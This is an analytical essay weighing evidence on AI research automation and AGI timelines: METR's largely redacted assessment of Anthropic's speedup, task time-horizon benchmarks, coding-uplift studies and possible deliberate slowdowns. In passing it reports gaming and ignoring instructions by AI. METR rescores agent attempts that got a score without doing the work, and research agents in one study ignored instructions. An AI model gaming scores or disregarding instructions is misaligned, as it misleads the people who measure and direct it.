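The best evidence about research automation is inside AI companies. The 1.7-fold speedup rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

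There are decent grounds for trusting METR's honesty. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the company's staff survey, partly for its sample size. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in firms they evaluate. But Anthropic still decides which evaluators to let in, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

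METR's judgment is harder to check than its honesty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. She wrote that a careful reader of METR's earlier report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face could interpret the findings about as well as she could. A reader of the redacted Anthropic report is in a much worse position to interpret its findings.

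So an outsider should ask how often METR would reach this conclusion if it were false. Suppose the fast view gave a speedup this large a 4% chance and the slow view gave it 0.5%. Seeing the speedup directly would favor the fast view by 8 to 1. Now suppose METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it were real and 2% of the time if it weren't. The ratio for the report is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.04+0.02\times0.96}{0.80\times0.005+0.02\times0.995}\approx 2.1$$

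If METR would be wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%, the ratio falls to 1.2. Possible errors lower the ratio this much because the speedup was unlikely on both views, and on the slow view most reports of one would be honest mistakes. A ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for a skeptic who respects METR, which is enough for them to take the report seriously but not to change their mind.

People who already believed the companies' accounts of their own progress should update less. Mowshowitz makes this point by asking what they expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Anthropic's agreement with the report also adds little evidence, because METR worked from the company's own data.

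That agreement comes from a letter of December 4 to a committee of the UK House of Commons. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Having a second group read the report would help if the committee found people able to judge the evidence, but the public would have to trust them too.

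According to White, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. If so, the public should be able to see this in the models Anthropic releases over the next year. That would support METR's estimate of the pace, but not its estimate of how much AI contributed to it.

### If AI companies slow down

The check works only if Anthropic keeps releasing its best models. In a written question dated November 30 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the Conservative MP David Reed referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model and to proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. The minister who replied confirmed neither. A pause in releases would only hide progress from the public, but a pause in development would void the insiders' forecasts.

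Those forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one happens, they will be void and neither view will have been shown wrong. That assumption is in doubt, partly because the forecasters themselves want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development if SAR is coming in 2027. Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to White, these include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI. Some slowing may already have happened. Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

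Suppose a substantial slowdown has a 40% chance of happening and would cut the insider's probability of TED-AI before 2028 from 50% to 5%. His overall probability is then 32%. If 2027 passes without TED-AI, a reader who doesn't know whether companies slowed down should favor the generalist by only 1.4 to 1. If she knows they did, the ratio is at most 1.05 to 1, so she has learned almost nothing about who was right.

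The LEAP question has no such condition, so the panel's late dates already include some chance of a slowdown. Politics may therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups, although a slowdown would have to last a very long time to explain a gap of two decades.

A deliberate slowdown might be evidence for the fast view, since companies and governments are more likely to slow AI down if its progress alarms them. The tests that remain usable would then come disproportionately from scenarios where progress was disappointing, which would bias them somewhat against the insiders. On the other hand, a company whose progress had stalled could claim it was slowing down out of caution, much as the skeptical forum post predicts. Evaluators with inside access could help distinguish a deliberate slowdown from a stall by reporting how much computing power the company used for training before and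 after the announcement.

Both sides could also agree now to extend deadlines instead of voiding them. For example, if the leading companies worked at half speed for six months, the end-of-2027 deadline would move to the end of March 2028. This wouldn't work for an indefinite halt, because the forecast would remain untested until the halt ended.

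## The length of tasks AI agents can finish

Both sides of the dispute use METR's benchmark, which estimates how long a task an AI agent can finish. The LEAP panel has forecast its results. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The two sides could still disagree about what a high score would imply about AGI.

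### How METR measures it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

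METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates, mostly from experts. Estimates were used for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026).

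The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Staff look for attempts that got the score without doing the work, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and rescore them. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂ *t* = α/β. The curve crosses 80% at a shorter task, where log₂ *t* = (α − 1.39)/β.

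When a model has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, its chance of success usually varies from task to task. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The humans in these tests also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

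### The record so far

In March 2025 METR reported that AI agents' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision left the estimated long-run doubling time at about 196 days, but shortened the estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

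Part of that apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. METR had also timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks.

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | January 2026 (revised) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
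| GPT-5 | January 2026 (revised) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 (revised) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | |

By spring, METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the models' limits. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

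Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, adding in the headline that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays from The Information that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The earlier results roughly agree with this, since going from 5.3 hours in late 2025 to about 40 hours a year later takes 2.9 doublings, or one every four months.

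A doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. There was no sign of this by November. The post also gave a median estimate of three years to AGI, so at least some people with short timelines would not be surprised if growth in the time horizon slowed.

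The update also tested judgment, and models did much worse there. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The significance of the evaluation result depends on how many designs the staff read and what they would have counted as useful. Still, designing an evaluation is AI research, and it is much closer than debugging a program to the "research taste" that insiders expect AI to acquire.

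### Forecasts and results

In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The panel has probably been too cautious. Between May and November, the best reported 50% horizon rose from at least 16 hours to about 40, a factor of 2.5 at most. If the 80% horizon rose by the same factor, it is now between 3 and 8 hours, and likely above the panel's medians.

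The panel's later dates look harder to defend. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.5 in December is a doubling about every seven months, which matches the old long-run pace. But the median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Taking the middle of each year, these medians imply that growth after December will slow to one doubling every 15 months for superforecasters and every 34 months for experts. Few individuals may have held exactly this view, but METR had seen no such slowdown. Starting from the May result, a seven-month doubling time would reach 8 hours by late February 2027, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have reached it in early October 2026.

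People much closer to the field have missed too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) retracted this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed over 100 hours. She had seen that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The reported work week is at the upper end of her first forecast and well short of her second. On current evidence her correction overshot, though she may yet be right, since stronger models may exist and she doubted that METR could measure horizons this long by December.

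Revising an estimate can also change how far a model seems to have fallen short of a forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. METR then estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2.3 hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without large jumps. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 is 3.6 hours, which makes the shortfall smaller but doesn't change his conclusion.

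### What the ends of 2027 and 2028 could show

From the same start, a trend that doubles every 3.6 months is about three times as high after one year as one that doubles every 7 months, and more than nine times as high after two. The table below starts both trends from 40 hours at the end of 2026. The dividing line is the geometric mean of the two predictions, and a result above it favors the faster trend.

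| End of | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling | Dividing line | Ratio, measurement error only | Ratio, pace may vary too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 400 hours | 130 hours | 230 hours | 3.8 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2028 | 4,100 hours | 430 hours | 1,300 hours | 18 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |

The ratios need an allowance for error, which can be roughly estimated from METR's confidence intervals. The interval extends about a factor of two either way for Claude Opus 4.5 and closer to three and a half for Opus 4.6. The table is based on the assumption that measured growth is within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time, which means a standard deviation of one doubling. At the end of 2027, the dividing line is 0.81 doublings from each trend, so a result falls on the correct side 79% of the time. The ratio for that date is therefore 0.79/0.21, or 3.8 to 1.

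The last column also allows the pace under each trend to differ from its nominal value by about 0.7 doublings a year. That figure is a judgment based on the gap between METR's estimates of 2.8 doublings a year for models since 2023 and 4.1 for models since 2024. This allowance matters most for 2028, where a ratio of 18 to 1 would be far too confident.

These ratios compare two trends, but neither side is committed to either one. If, for example, the insider gives the faster trend an 80% chance of continuing and the generalist gives it 40%, a result above 230 hours at the end of 2027 favors the insider view by only 1.4 to 1, and a result below it favors the generalist view by 1.6 to 1. At the end of 2028, the ratios are 1.6 to 1 and 1.9 to 1. This evidence is much weaker than the comparison of the two trends suggests, because a generalist can easily accept fast growth on this benchmark.

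METR may also be unable to tell whether a model is above or below the line. Typically about four people attempt each task, so timing one 1,300-hour task would take over 5,000 hours of expert work. METR will probably have to rely on estimates, or report only that a model is above some limit. If that limit is below the dividing line, the result would not support either side.

### Whether the hours mean what they seem to

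METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 26 AI models, and got better predictions on tasks held out from the fit. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose by about the same amount with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

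The rise in ability still looks real, but its conversion into hours is less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, those scores almost matched METR's published horizons.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the checkpoints, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the roughly 30 hours that the old suite covered. If the rise slows again, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from 100 hours to 1,000. If it speeds up, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this criticism to all measures of AI, since none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement.

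Cotra gives a reason to expect flattening. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people can usually break a month-long project into parts for different workers. Most very long tasks may therefore be collections of shorter ones. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

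The estimates of how long tasks take people also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times and people's failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time could also be wrong.

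A forecast of how fast the horizon grows is therefore safer than a forecast of its length in hours. Most of these errors would not undermine the forecast that "the horizon will double at least three times in 2027, on a fixed set of tasks", but they might undermine the forecast that "the horizon will exceed 230 hours".

### How far the skill extends

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, which also makes them easy to use in reinforcement learning. So the benchmark mostly measures the kind of work that AI companies can most easily train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

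METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it also found similar exponential growth in other domains, which matters for the insiders' case because ordinary work will catch up if it is merely behind. At the current pace, a domain with a horizon 40 times shorter would be 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months, behind.

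Ramez Naam doubts that AI use in practice is catching up with the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam puts the benchmark's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

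His estimate of the gap is probably too large. He converted the 26.7 hours from Epoch's general index of AI capability, but METR's results suggest an 80% horizon of at most about 8 hours. OpenAI's internal figure is up to 40 times shorter than that, rather than 133 times shorter. Some of the remaining gap may come from how people estimate the length of the work, since an employee who knows the project finishes a task faster than METR's newcomers. But these effects are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. The two models in the title lead Epoch's capability index.

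The slower growth is the more serious challenge to insiders' timelines, but the evidence covers only four months at one company. METR also estimates that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, which suggests some of the benchmark skill carries over to real work.

Requiring higher reliability would add a further delay. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same logistic curve held at higher reliability, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. If they do, agents would reach a given task length at 99% reliability about 28 months after reaching it at 50%, or 55 months after if the doubling time returned to seven months.

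### How long a task an Automated Coder must manage

To forecast AGI from the time horizon, insiders need to estimate the horizon at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Cotra's argument suggests that 80 hours could be enough, while someone who thinks large projects need one mind to understand the whole might require a year's work or more. The table shows what three such requirements would mean, starting from an 80% horizon of 8 hours at the end of 2026, which may be generous.

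| Horizon required at 80% | Date with 3.6-month doubling | Date with 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | End of 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| 20,000 hours (ten work-years) | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

The task horizon an Automated Coder would need matters about as much as how fast horizons grow. The AI Futures forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, which should be at least as hard to build as an Automated Coder, but on steady exponential growth the horizon would reach only about 80 hours by then. For their forecast to hold, a fairly short horizon must be enough, growth must speed up further, or the models inside companies must be well ahead of those METR has measured in public. Insiders could make their forecast easier to test by saying which of these they are relying on.

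None of these dates is an AGI date, since LEAP's definition requires skill in every primarily non-physical occupation.

### What each result should change

A reader who gives the insider view a 10% chance should raise that to about 14% if the 50% horizon is above 230 hours at the end of 2027, and lower it to about 7% if the horizon is below that. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 59% or 39%, respectively. The 2028 result should then replace the 2027 one in the calculation, because both measure the same trend and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the evidence twice.

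Generalists should change their forecasts of the benchmark much more than their AGI dates. Those who don't expect agents to finish 8-hour tasks 80% of the time until 2028 or 2030 should move that date to 2027 or earlier, unless they have a reason to think growth will soon slow sharply. They should move their AGI date earlier too only if they think software skill will spread to other work.

A stall would be the most damaging result for the insider view. If the best 50% horizon is still under 100 hours at the end of 2028, with suitable tasks available and no deliberate slowdown, it will be well below even the seven-month trend. On the assumptions above, this would favor the generalist view by about 3 to 1, and by more if generalists had expected a stall.

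The judgment tests already provide a little evidence. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If insiders would have given a 40% chance that at least one would be useful, and generalists 15%, this result favors generalists by 1.4 to 1. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. Repeating the test at the end of 2027 would provide more evidence than another doubling in the length of tasks that a program can score, because generalists have conceded much less about AI's judgment.

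The horizon on real work inside companies could be more informative still. Starting from 12 minutes in autumn 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon would reach about 36 hours by the end of 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only about 3 hours if it doubled every 7 months. If insiders gave a 60% chance to a figure above 10 hours and generalists gave 15%, a figure above 10 hours would favor insiders by 4 to 1, and a lower figure would favor generalists by 2.1 to 1. This check depends on OpenAI and Google continuing to publish such data. Naam notes that Anthropic has not yet released anything as detailed.

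## Automation of software engineering and AI research

AI agents can finish some software tasks that take a person a work week. The insiders' forecast also requires AI to speed up AI research and then take it over.

### From code to research

Six milestones lie between AI that writes code and AI that runs research:

1. AI writes most of a company's code.
2. Engineers get more done. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up their work.
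3. The company delivers more finished software.
4. The company has an Automated Coder (AC), worth more to it than all its human software engineers.
5. AI makes the company's models improve faster overall.
6. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and no longer needs human researchers.

The order isn't strict. In particular, progress can speed up before an AC arrives, and METR thinks it already has at Anthropic.

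The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence for either view, because both are compatible with a high share. Company leaders have made well-known predictions about the share, but it is hard to measure from outside. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) could trace AI use in only 17% of recent pull requests (proposed code changes) in 2,135 open-source AI repositories, and treats that figure as a minimum.

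The two views diverge at the fifth milestone. Generalists expect capable coding agents soon, but anyone who expects AGI in the 2040s presumably thinks that even with faster coding, research will be limited by other things, such as the computing power for experiments or the judgment to choose them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a think tank report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a similar split. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

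The views also differ on what would happen after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is developed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often doubt that such a system could quickly learn everything else, because it would still need data from other fields.

### Why faster researchers speed up progress by less

If AI doubles the speed of a company's researchers, its models will improve less than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two reasons. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training, and researchers' labor speeds up only the algorithms. Finding better algorithms, in turn, takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, a labor uplift of *u* multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by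 √*u*. The overall pace then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{g_C+\sqrt{u}\;g_A}{g_C+g_A}$$

Here *g*<sub>C</sub> is the growth rate of training compute and *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency before AI contributed much. Cotra's figures imply that *g*<sub>A</sub> was between one and two times *g*<sub>C</sub>, which gives these results:

| Labor uplift | Speedup of overall progress |
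|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.15–1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2–1.3x |
| 4x | 1.5–1.7x |
| 9x | 2–2.3x |

The table applies to the start of a speedup. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. The uplift therefore has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs an uplift of about 10x to keep progress at double its old rate.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls labor uplift "serial labor acceleration". A 4x uplift means that AI is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate.

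A figure like "1.7x" is therefore ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research once estimated a labor uplift of 1.7x, which would speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20%. The AI Futures Project's 1.7x is a speedup of overall progress at Anthropic, which would require a labor uplift of roughly 4x to 6x.

### What developers deliver

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

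The slowdown has ended, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the follow-up study from February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. The true figure was probably higher, because some developers stayed out of the study, or kept tasks out of it, where they expected AI to help most. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output well. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

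The trial's lasting lesson is that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. This is a reason to discount surveys such as the one METR (2026) published in May. Respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies a labor uplift of more than 2x under standard economic models, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

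*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Newcomers didn't cause the increase, since the rate rose slightly more among the 246 developers active in both periods. The share of changes later reverted didn't rise, though reviews took about 12% longer after a developer adopted AI. But the firm had made pull requests a target, which developers can meet by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

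The third milestone is more finished software, which more pull requests may not lead to. If diffusion is slow, much of the gain in code will not reach products. This loss would matter less for AI research, because a lab can use a new experiment immediately, without packaging it for customers or waiting for them to download it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on the fifth milestone. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's researchers studied internal benchmark scores, training metrics, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The researchers did not try the unreleased models themselves.

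Most of the team thought the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic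 had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later speedup look bigger.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, but outsiders can't test them.

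The evidence that AI caused the speedup is weaker than the evidence that the speedup happened. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and its staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

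*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. The speedup so far comes mainly from AI that helps human researchers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speedup from growing over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

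Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. To meet it, progress must be at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### Why the AI Futures Project was surprised

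In August, the AI Futures Project had started to forecast AC from coding uplift. The simplest version of its method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at AC at 20x. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

That put AC in May 2028. The starting level has a fairly small effect on this date. If the true uplift in August was 1.2x, the top of METR's trial range, the same method gives spring 2029. The doubling time matters more and rests on weaker evidence. Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

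On these numbers, coding uplift would have reached about 2.5x by November. Even if all research labor had sped up that much, overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before under Cotra's model. The 1.7x speedup was also unlikely under the AI Futures Project's full model, with less than a 4% chance in even its most aggressive version. Others close to the field were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, though six weeks before the report Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5x.

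The forecast dates then moved much earlier. In August the three forecasters' median dates for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). In November all three expected SAR, which is harder, during 2027. In August they had judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI progress can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the shift came from new information, and another report could reverse some of it.

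Predicting SAR from the present speedup also requires an estimate of AI's research taste. In the median simulated history that matched a 1.7x speedup, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's judgment tests make that hard to believe. Requiring the simulations to match a 1.2x speedup in May as well made the predicted dates later. Another method extrapolates the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index, and gives SAR in July or December 2027, depending on how much weight is given to staff reports. These methods share much of the same Anthropic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

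### The case for a smaller effect

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute used for experiments. Greenblatt's model of AI progress implies that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no change in AI uplift. Tadepalli expects that experimental compute did grow faster than usual, because a company should give its researchers more compute as they become more productive. If so, AI still contributed indirectly to the speedup, but the company can sustain this growth only as long as it can get enough chips.

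Tadepalli also doubts the large estimates of labor uplift. Under the same model, a 7x uplift would mean that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing power. He calculates that this implies a labor uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x.

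His estimate is probably too low for the total effect of AI, because OpenAI asked researchers to compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. But if progress sped up by 1.4x, as the analysis that includes other labs suggests, his figures of 1.24x from experimental compute and 1.1x from AI would explain nearly all of it. A generalist can accept this reading without thinking that METR was careless, but she has to assume that the redacted evidence is weaker than METR believes.

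METR could easily narrow the disagreement by reporting how fast Anthropic's experimental compute had grown, even as a rough range. Readers could then see whether Tadepalli's main alternative is possible.

### Can AI do the research itself?

A speedup from AI assistance could level off if human judgment remains the bottleneck, so it matters whether AI can do research alone. AI can carry out known procedures. For example, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

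Inventing a procedure is harder than following one. A direct test of invention would be to give a model a budget for experiments and ask it to find a training method as good as one that researchers developed recently and the model has not seen.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, so that the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, which the original authors reviewed and rejected. The failures, which included ignoring instructions, also occurred with a second model and a different agent setup. The sample is only two papers, and the original authors may be hard on rivals to their own work, though they also know best what a good answer would look like.

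Letting agents choose the research question doesn't seem to help. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers without human research input. AI reviewers gave them favorable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and low in novelty.

These failures are consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly helps people at Anthropic and does not yet replace them. The failures are modest evidence against SAR in 2027. If insiders would have given a 30% chance of success in tests like these by autumn 2026, and generalists 10%, the failures favor generalists by 0.90/0.70, or about 1.3 to 1. The ratio is small because few people on either side expected success so soon.

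### What the LEAP panel expected

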